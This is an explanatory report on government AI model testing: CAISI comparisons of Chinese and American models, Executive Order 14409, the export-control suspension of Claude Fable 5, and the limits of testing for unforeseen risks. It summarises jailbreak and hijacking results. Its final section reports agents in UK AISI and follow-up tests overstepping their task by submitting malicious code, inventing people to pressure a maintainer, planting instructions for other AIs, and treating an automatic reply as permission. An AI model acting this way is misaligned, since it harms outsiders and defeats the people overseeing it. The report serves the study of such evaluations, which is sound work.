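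The center ran the DeepSeek models itself instead of using the company's online service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Many businesses would run them the same way, but the results may not apply to DeepSeek's own service, where the company could add filters.

In November 2025 the center tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, "in particular" in hacking and mathematics. CAISI's own scores suggest that this description understates the improvement. On CVE-Bench, Kimi scored 50.5%, up from 36.7% for DeepSeek V3.1. On one of the two mathematics tests it scored 93.1%, slightly above GPT-5. But on Cybench the two Chinese models tied at 40%, far below GPT-5's 73.5%. Kimi's answers were more censored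 when the questions were in Chinese, matching about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English.

The report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026, is the most useful for understanding how the center compares countries. CAISI (2026) combined the results of many benchmarks into one ability score, using the basic ability-and-difficulty formula from the previous section. On this scale, 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were

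10^(460/400) ≈ 14 times as high.

If DeepSeek V4 had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance. DeepSeek's closest match in ability was GPT-5, which was about eight months old, so the center concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind.

DeepSeek's own tests had put V4 level with American models that were only about two months old. The difference depends largely on three benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported:

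- CTF-Archive-Diamond, 285 difficult hacking challenges: DeepSeek V4 scored 32%, which the center estimated from a subset of the challenges, and GPT-5.5 scored 71%.
- PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language: 44% against 78%.
- ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with a semi-private set of puzzles: 46% against 79%.

DeepSeek V4 scored within three points of GPT-5.5 on the three mathematics tests. The center gave equal weight to five subjects, and to each benchmark within a subject. If those weights apply to the nine benchmarks used to test V4, the three on which it did worst account for half the total weight.

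The center chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not have picked them to fit those results. Developers can also train on public tests, deliberately or not, and the mathematics tests were too easy to separate the models, which all scored near 100%. Eight months is therefore a reasonable estimate, though a different choice of subjects could give a different one.

### Two later reports

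The gap looked smaller by the summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. The center judged the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The strongest American models were still well ahead at developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. On ExploitBench, which tests this with 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2%.

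GLM-5.2's security results were mixed. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it, and it refused most openly malicious hacking requests even when the center added a jailbreak. But it never refused to work on exploits when the center's instructions weren't openly malicious, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. Anyone running an open-weight model can also remove its refusals, so these safeguards only protect against people who leave them in place.

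The latest report, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers a joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3. It was published on 23 July 2026, four days before the planned release of the model's weights. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. On ExploitBench, it never managed to run code of the attacker's choosing, the most serious outcome, while those American models did so on an average of 20 of 41 flaws.

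However, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. An occasional success matters more for an open-weight model because nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released.

### The main results

| Model | Date | What was tested | Result | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Published November 2024 | Biology, hacking, software, safeguards | 32.5% of hacking challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model; public jailbreaks usually worked | No changes announced; Anthropic had the findings before release |
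| OpenAI o1 | December 2024 | Biology, hacking, software | 45% on Cybench, against 35% | No changes announced; OpenAI had initial findings before release |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), as an agent | Published January 2025 | Resistance to hijacking | Attack success rose from 11% to 81% with new attacks | The center released improved tests |
| ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 | Product security | Two flaws; combined attack worked about half the time | OpenAI fixed them within one business day |
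| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Reported September 2025 | Classifiers against jailbreaks | Several ways around them | Anthropic patched weaknesses and redesigned part of the safeguards |
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Published September 2025 | Ability, cost, security, censorship | R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests under a jailbreak, against 8% | No changes by DeepSeek reported |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Ability, censorship, adoption | 40% on Cybench, against 73.5% for GPT-5 | No changes by Moonshot reported |
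| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Ability, cost | About eight months behind; usually cheaper than a similar American model | No changes by DeepSeek reported |
| GLM-5.2 | Published July 2026 | Ability, security, safeguards | About six months behind; resisted public hijacking attacks | No changes by Z.ai reported |
| Kimi K3 | Published July 2026 | Hacking | Completed a simulated network attack in 1 of 10 attempts | No changes by Moonshot reported |

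### Where are the other evaluations?

The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* repeats the center's figure of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. By then the center had published five reports on specific models: the two joint reports of 2024, one on DeepSeek's first three models, one on Kimi K2 Thinking and one on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The hijacking experiment and the Llama pilot bring the count to seven, roughly one in six of the evaluations.

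The comparison is rough because the center hasn't defined what it counts as one evaluation. If each model counts separately, including the American ones used for comparison, the published results cover about 20 by name. The center also used data on 35 models to calculate the DeepSeek V4 ability score. Much of the total could therefore be ordinary benchmark runs on released models, with only a handful of secret tests before release, or the reverse. The center published two more reports in July 2026, on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but neither explains the total.

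Outsiders can check much of what the center published about Chinese models. The models' weights are available, most of the benchmarks are public, and the later reports give the computing budget, agent software and model settings. The center also reproduced some of the developers' own scores to make sure it had set the models up properly.

Outsiders can't check other results, because the center's own hijacking test, its safeguard questions and PortBench are private. They also can't obtain the American models with safeguards turned off, which the center used for some comparisons. Even public benchmarks can give inconsistent results. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in its own report and 24% in the Kimi K3 report two weeks later, with no explanation. The difference is larger than the first report's error margin of 0.9 points, but too small to change any conclusion here.

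Outsiders also cannot check whether the unpublished evaluations found anything serious, whether developers fixed it, or whether the center tested a particular model before its release.

### Do the tests of Chinese models serve trade policy?

The center's tests of Chinese models serve, at least partly, US competition with China, and the administration has been open about this. The center said it tested DeepSeek because the president's AI Action Plan directs it to study Chinese frontier models and publish the results. Its mandate also includes assessing the adoption of foreign AI, the state of international competition, security flaws and foreign influence. Announcing the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous.

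Some of the measurements are hard to explain as safety testing. For its 2025 report, the center counted downloads and compared prices. It found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini. These figures are useful to businesses choosing a supplier and to a government that wants them to choose an American one, but they are little help in judging whether DeepSeek is dangerous.

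The more serious charge is that policy distorted the measurements themselves, but the reports provide little support for it. By 2026 the center was publishing favorable results about Chinese models, which trade officials would not have wanted. It found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. It had chosen GPT-5.4 mini by a stated rule, as the only American model that was neither much worse than DeepSeek V4 on public benchmarks nor much more expensive per token. It also called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release, and reported that the model resisted hijacking well. The center's mandate includes looking for backdoors in foreign models, and none of its announcements about these models mentions finding one.

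The closest thing to an independent replication is a jailbreak test from January 2025, eight months before the center's report. Researchers from the technology company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek R1. According to Fortune (2025), all 50 worked, whereas other leading models resisted at least some. The prompts and the model version differed from the center's, so the test doesn't confirm the 94% figure, but it makes the general finding hard to dismiss as propaganda. UK AISI's part in the Kimi K3 test is weaker support, because UK AISI and the center are close partners and published one set of results together.

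Politics seems to mainly affect which models the center writes about and how officials describe the results, so a reader can reasonably rely on the scores while ignoring the secretary's summary.

### Do results on American models stay private?

The center's reports on Chinese models include American models throughout for comparison. The GLM-5.2 report shows that GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of the CTF-Archive challenges and that Mythos Preview led on ExploitBench. The center ran those tests with some of the American models' safeguards turned off, so it published information about dangerous abilities that outsiders couldn't easily have measured.

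But these comparisons are a poor substitute for a report on an American model. They consist mostly of ability scores, with little about what went wrong or how hard the safeguards were to defeat. The Kimi K3 report doesn't name the "most cyber-capable" American models whose scores it gives. The center hasn't published a successor to the 2024 reports on Claude and o1, although it signed agreements with more developers in 2026.

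There are good reasons for some secrecy. Publishing a flaw before the developer has fixed it would help attackers, and a company that voluntarily shares an unreleased model could stop doing so if the center embarrassed it. The center can test a Chinese open-weight model without the developer's permission, which explains part of the imbalance without assuming a political motive. NIST said its work with OpenAI and Anthropic was meant to protect American companies from security threats, but it did not say why it left the details to those two developers.

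The center has published scores for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, only in reports about DeepSeek and Kimi, and none of this explains why. Anyone can download gpt-oss, so the center didn't need OpenAI's permission to test it or publish the results. Confidentiality also doesn't explain why the center hasn't described flaws that companies fixed long ago. OpenAI itself described the ChatGPT Agent flaws about two months after the testing, so the center could have published its own account then without putting anyone at risk.

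## Can the government delay or stop a model's release?

The US government has no general power to require its approval before an AI model is released. But in June 2026, OpenAI delayed the full launch of one model at the government's request, and a government order under export control law forced Anthropic to withdraw two others from all customers worldwide. It is still unclear whether that order was legal.

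### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after months of argument over how far it should go. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft would have made government review mandatory, and the draft that Trump abandoned in May asked for 90 days of access instead of the signed order's 30.

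Section 3 of the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) covers new models. It gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and to set a threshold. A model that passes the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director (the president's adviser on cybersecurity), the president's science and technology assistant, the director of CISA and officials in the Defense Department.

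Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. It lets a developer ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" that get the model early. The partners are meant to use the model to make critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, more secure.

NIST has only a consulting role. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work and must consult several offices, including the Commerce Department through NIST's director. The NSA director doesn't have to consult NIST about which models are covered, and the order doesn't mention the center, then called CAISI. The law firm Ropes & Gray described putting an intelligence agency in the lead on evaluating commercial AI as a significant choice.

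Under section 3(c), section 3 does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what officials can do under section 3 and is not a general ban on licensing. Section 5 preserves any powers that agencies already have under other laws. It also provides that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer who thought the voluntary review had become compulsory could not sue based on section 3(c) alone.

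### An imagined model goes through the process

Suppose a developer is finishing a model that seems unusually good at hacking. It wants a group of banks and power companies to have the model on 1 March 2027, before the public does. Under the order's text, the process would run like this:

1. The developer asks the government whether the model is covered. It may decline to ask. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the choice as "whether, when and on what terms to participate".
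2. Government testers run the classified benchmarks, and the NSA director decides. The developer may withdraw, but it has no vote on the threshold and may not know what it is.
3. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access, starting on 30 January at the earliest. It may decline, or offer a shorter period.
4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners. The developer may decline to do this jointly, and the order doesn't give either side the final word.
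5. The partners receive the model on 1 March. The order sets no length for this stage.
6. The developer releases the model to the public when it chooses. Even if testers found something alarming in February, section 3 gives them no power to postpone the release.

The 30 days count back from the release to partners, so the public could wait much longer than a month. The order has no rule for counting them if a developer releases a model directly to the public. The finished framework may settle such details, but the government has kept it secret.

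### The unpublished framework

On 3 August 2026 a White House official confirmed that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and the White House met companies the next day to discuss it. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft took part and that the White House had no plans to publish the document. The White House also withheld the testing metrics and the date when companies would start using them, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

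The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when the legal publication Lawfare returned to the subject. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction could end joint tests like those the center and UK AISI ran on Claude and o1 in 2024.

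The government has apparently not named any company that signed up or any model that went through the process. In late August, the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wants access to "all" AI models, but he did not say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who implemented the order, lost his job in November, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. His successor, Kirsten Davies, was the Defense Department's chief information officer.

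### Criticisms of the order

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmarks are badly designed, or the threshold is too high, nobody outside the NSA has the access needed to notice. The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint independent assessors from federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centers have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

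There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmarks secret. If a threshold were public, hostile governments would learn which abilities the NSA worries about, and developers could train a model to score just below it. But secrecy doesn't require the same agency to do both jobs, since outside assessors with security clearances could check the work without publishing it. The order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which could help if they do it often.

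The tests also cover only hacking. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes them as cybersecurity assessments of a model's offensive abilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a pathogen would never become a covered frontier model. The center can still test such a model for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements with developers. But those agreements are also voluntary, and the results of a biological test would not trigger the order's 30-day window or its partner stage.

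Officials had a practical reason to start with hacking, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that spring. The narrow scope is a sensible first step, but it is a poor fit for monitoring new kinds of risk because the order responds to a danger that a company had already demonstrated and announced.

Funding is another weakness. Only Congress can appropriate money, so the order relies on existing appropriations. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funds for the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, a new body meant to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The resources for the benchmarks are unclear too. The Congressional Research Service also warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would give attackers a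 valuable target.

Most complaints from industry and its allies are about the trusted partners. Early access to the best hacking model is valuable, and the order sets no criteria for who should get it. According to Tom's Hardware, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that this could lead to "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organization does. That seems an improvement with little downside, since NIST could publish the criteria without revealing anything about the classified tests.

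### How Claude Fable 5 went offline

The administration required Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, which the Congressional Research Service does not name. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Fable 5 was on general sale with safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 went to a limited group with some safeguards lifted.

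The government acted shortly after Anthropic launched them, and only ten days after Trump signed the order with its promise of a voluntary process:

- 12 June 2026: At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic receives a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It needs a license before any foreign person may have access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic cannot separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it disables both models for everyone.
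- 23 June: A customer with employees in Canada, Legion LegalTech, sues to overturn the letter.
- 26 June: A second letter exempts certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 stays offline.
- 30 June: Commerce lifts the controls on both models.
- 1 July: Customers begin to get Fable 5 back.

The controls lasted 18 days.

### Did the evidence justify the order?

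According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the government acted after learning of a report that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the administration's version of events. He said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the administration imposed controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

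Anthropic considered the flaw minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few simple, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. According to Aydoğan Ağlarcı's *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (2026), the letter gave no details of the government's concern, and officials described the jailbreak method to the company only verbally. The method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which is also ordinary work for people who defend computer systems.

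Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers export controls. He told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call." According to S&P Global (2026), when members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the center as the part of Commerce that assesses models. The center's work may therefore have contributed to the strongest action the government has taken against an AI developer. But Kessler didn't describe any test of Fable 5, and the center hasn't published one.

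Anthropic argued that a general rule of withdrawing models over one narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry. The center's results support this, because government testers have found ways around most of the safeguards they attacked. But the same jailbreak matters more on a model that is better at hacking, and Fable 5 has the abilities of Mythos 5 beneath its safeguards. The government needed to show that an attacker would get more from a jailbroken Fable 5 than from models already on sale. Anthropic says it checked this and that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same thing. The government has not published contrary evidence, so its case is unproven, though it may know more than it has disclosed.

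The government's broader conflict with Anthropic makes its account harder to trust. The Defense Department had already labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

### Was the order legal?

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs an export license for a particular item. These letters take effect immediately, without the public comment a new rule would require. Commerce had often used them to stop sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security. Kessler said that, unlike license applications, the letters don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, and this one had no interagency review.

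Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Neither fits well. The second concerns particular countries, while the letter restricted foreign persons everywhere, including Canadians. A bigger problem is that Fable 5's customers never receive the model. They send prompts over the internet and get answers back, while the weights stay with Anthropic. BIS issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export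 controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

The government could respond that access to a model can leak some of its technology, because a foreign laboratory can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unpersuasive because of how export rules treat ordinary software. Engineers can, with a lot of work, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet showing that version to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export.

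Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more sympathetic, calling the legal framework at least plausible on its face. He suggested that a model's answers might be controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. He wrote this the day before Bloomberg published the letter, which restricted the models themselves and did not mention their answers. According to Gizmodo, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all.

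The order's legal basis was probably strongest for keeping Anthropic's foreign employees away from the model's weights and weakest for cutting off ordinary customers. A court might have settled the question, but Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion LegalTech sued, so the judge may have nothing left to decide.

### How the suspension ended

Anthropic negotiated the return of its models. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the company promised to look for and address security problems, help with standards for later models, and report malicious use to the government. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear what the company had changed in the model or its safeguards. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the suspension made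 Fable 5 safer.

Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. That wording would fit a licensing system, which the president had disclaimed in an order he signed four weeks earlier.

### How voluntary is the voluntary process?

OpenAI faced milder government intervention in the same weeks. It showed the government GPT-5.6 before the launch and, at the government's request, released it first to a small group of vetted partners. Chief executive Sam Altman said he did not object to extensive safety testing, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

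OpenAI could have refused without penalty under section 3, but it made its decision while a competitor's best models were offline. Kessler made the connection explicit a month later, when a congressman asked him what would make the next developer come forward. He answered that developers who skip the order's process now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models.

This probably makes the voluntary process more effective, since few companies will risk losing their main product for weeks. It also removes much of the protection in 3(c). A developer can decline at any step above, but it cannot know whether a license letter will follow or what test result would prompt one.

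### What powers exist apart from the voluntary process?

| Power | What the government can do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls (Commerce) | Require a license, immediately and by private letter, before foreign persons get a model | Remote use may not be an export; US citizens and permanent residents are exempt |
| Emergency economic powers (the president and the Treasury) | Block dealings that involve foreign interests, including some cloud services | The law exempts "informational materials", which may include a model's answers |
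| Supply chain risk designation (Defense Department) | Bar defense contractors from using a company's technology | Other customers can still buy it; Anthropic sued over its designation |
| Criminal law (Justice Department) | Prosecute people who use AI to break into computers | Applies to misuse, not to the release of a model |

None of these lets the government keep a model from Americans until it passes a test. Americans lost Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. A developer that had verified its customers' citizenship or residence could perhaps have kept serving most of them under the same letter.

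The Commerce Department could make its use of export controls more predictable by publishing a control for models above a stated level of ability, as Mayer Brown suggests. Developers would then know in advance which models need a license, and the government would have to defend one standard for everyone.

Timing matters most for open-weight models. A model's weights are the part that most clearly counts as technology, so Commerce would have a fairly strong case for requiring a license before a company published them. But the export rules exempt software that is already widely available, and nobody can recall copies that people have downloaded. So the government would need to know about the danger before the release, and under current rules that depends largely on whether the developer chooses to submit the model for testing.

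## Can testing find a risk that nobody has foreseen?

Testing can reveal a risk that nobody foresaw, but mostly by luck, and only when someone looks at more than the score. In July 2026, for example, AI agents in a hacking test at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tried to deceive real people on the internet, though nobody had asked them to. The test did not score this behavior, and the institute found out because of an alarm on its network.

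### What a benchmark leaves out

Testers learn from a benchmark only what they built it to measure. In a capture-the-flag challenge, for example, the scoring software checks only whether the agent found the hidden flag. An agent that gets the flag by tricking a stranger out of a password gets the same score as one that finds a flaw in the target. If the trick fails, the agent scores zero, just as it would if it had given up.

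This makes it easy to read too much into a good result. In December 2025, UK AISI summed up two years of testing. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, the institute had seen early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only in tightly controlled experiments, and no model it tested had shown harmful or spontaneous behavior. That may well have been true of those models, but seven months later, newer models behaved differently.

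### The 122 runs of July 2026

To compare a new cyber range with an existing one, UK AISI tested seven models on both, in 122 runs. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, but the agents had open internet access so they could download tools. The institute had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes both choices as common practice, because testers want to see the most a model can do.

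On 28 July the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff traced it to an agent that had submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project. They stopped all the runs within about an hour, then searched the records with software and by hand. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run.

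In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer, who refused, to accept the code. Agents also tried to get real people to run malicious files, and planted instructions meant for other AI systems. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only a vigilant person had prevented it.

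The set-up explains part of this. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible within the rules, and the institute hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. On the day UK AISI published its findings, a second outside tester reported similar behavior by Anthropic and OpenAI models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute's mistakes are therefore probably not the whole explanation.

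### How many runs does it take to see rare behavior?

Several of the government tests described earlier gave a model ten attempts at a task. Ten attempts can easily miss something that happens as often as the July behavior did. If each run has a 10 in 122 chance (8.2%) of an unsanctioned action, the chance that ten further runs show nothing is

(1 − 10/122)¹⁰ ≈ 0.43.

Testers would see no cases 43% of the time. They would need about 35 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

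The calculation also works in reverse, from a clean test to the rates it can't rule out. If a tester does 30 runs and sees nothing wrong, the true rate of bad behavior could still be almost one in ten. At a rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%, all 30 runs would be clean one time in 20. Statisticians estimate this upper limit as roughly 3/n after n clean runs, a shortcut called the rule of three.

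The 8.2% rate is only an illustration, because it pools seven models that behaved very differently. UK AISI's counts imply that Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35.

| Assumed rate | Chance that ten runs show nothing | Runs needed for a 95% chance of one case |
|---|---|---|
| All models pooled, 8.2% | 43% | About 35 |
| Mythos 5, 21% | 10% | About 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.9% | 75% | About 103 |

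The other five models had no cases in 44 runs. If the runs were split evenly, each model had about nine, and nine runs without a case are compatible with a true rate as high as 28%. The test therefore didn't rule out the problem in any of them. The 28% figure also assumes that the runs were independent, which they weren't, since some agents used what others had left behind.

The rarer a behavior is, the more expensive it is to find by testing. Testers need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing an action that occurs in one run in 1,000. On UK AISI's hardest range, a median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000 for one model in one setting. A product that did a million such jobs a week would take the action about 1,000 times in its first week.

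### Open-ended red teaming

In open-ended red teaming, skilled testers spend time looking for anything that goes wrong with a model, without following a fixed list of tasks. They can find weaknesses that nobody had thought to list. They need a working version of the model, preferably with its safeguards off, and the results depend heavily on their imagination.

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) does red teaming, both alone and with the TRAINS Taskforce. This can work well. In ChatGPT Agent, the center found flaws that combined ordinary software bugs with hijacking, a combination no standard benchmark covered. But in all the red teaming the center has published, an attacker hijacks an agent or gets around its safeguards. It hasn't published a search for harmful things an agent does when nobody is attacking it.

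AI models can now do part of the search for unforeseen risks. In Petri, an open-source tool, one model, the "auditor," simulates another model's surroundings and tests how that model behaves in many scenarios. UK AISI used its own version of Petri to build a test based on the July surprise.

### The test of GPT-6 Astra

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. A supply-chain attack reaches a target through software the target uses, as the Mythos 5 agent had tried to do. The researchers had an AI model write 100 scenarios in which an agent faces a difficult hacking challenge, earlier attempts have failed, and internet access seems to be on by accident. Most runs started from a summary of the earlier work, so the researchers didn't have to wait hours for an agent to get stuck. Other AI models simulated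 everything outside the agent, so it could not reach any real system or person. The researchers ran each scenario five times, again with the developer's cyber classifiers off.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out a simulated supply-chain attack on outsiders in 29.2% of runs, though nobody had asked for one. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which had fewer scenarios.

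In the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to attack, it attacked in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added a sentence telling it that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it attacked in 4 of 49. Without that sentence, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs in the same scenarios. It always got the same automatic reply, which told it to continue and use its best judgement, and it treated this reply as approval in 44% of runs.

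These rates don't predict how often Astra would do this in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to bring the behavior out. The comparison between models is more informative, but it has two problems. The researchers picked those ten scenarios because Astra had behaved badly in them. If the total of 500 runs includes them, leaving them out would only lower Astra's rate from 29% to about 27%. More importantly, some runs ended while a model was still stuck on an early step, such as creating a fake account, so part of the gap between Astra and Sol may reflect skill at carrying out an attack rather than readiness to start one.

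OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both results can be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations. An official who had seen only OpenAI's 0% would have had no reason to expect UK AISI's 29%. OpenAI seems to accept that tests have this limit. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added a note that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

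The new test still covers only one type of misbehavior. Souly and colleagues say they are very unlikely to have found every relevant kind, and UK AISI called spotting new kinds of failure "an urgent and open technical question".

### Reading the transcripts

A transcript is the full record of what an agent did in a run. Reviewers who read it can notice actions that nobody requested, whatever the agent's score, even in tests run for another purpose. They need complete logs and preferably the model's written reasoning, which UK AISI had for the models it studied.

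The center does some of this when it searches transcripts for cheating. UK AISI also looks for cheating and has found it in every one of its cyber evaluations. But these searches mostly reveal ways to get an undeserved score. They could miss an agent that harasses a stranger, because harassment may not earn a score.

Anthropic made a much larger search after its models broke into outside systems during hacking tests. Software flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. Claude found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic hadn't missed another break-in of the same kind. But it provides little evidence about harm that leaves no sign of internet access, and Anthropic relied on one of its own models to judge the others.

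The model's written reasoning can also mislead a reviewer. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the July attack in a simulation. Mythos 5 often stated that the maintainer was simulated, and gave poor reasons. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers then added increasing evidence to its notes that the maintainer was a real person. The model increasingly answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm someone, but it kept attacking when they let it continue the task. In 3 of 25 replays, it attacked even though its notes contained a section with instructions not to attack.

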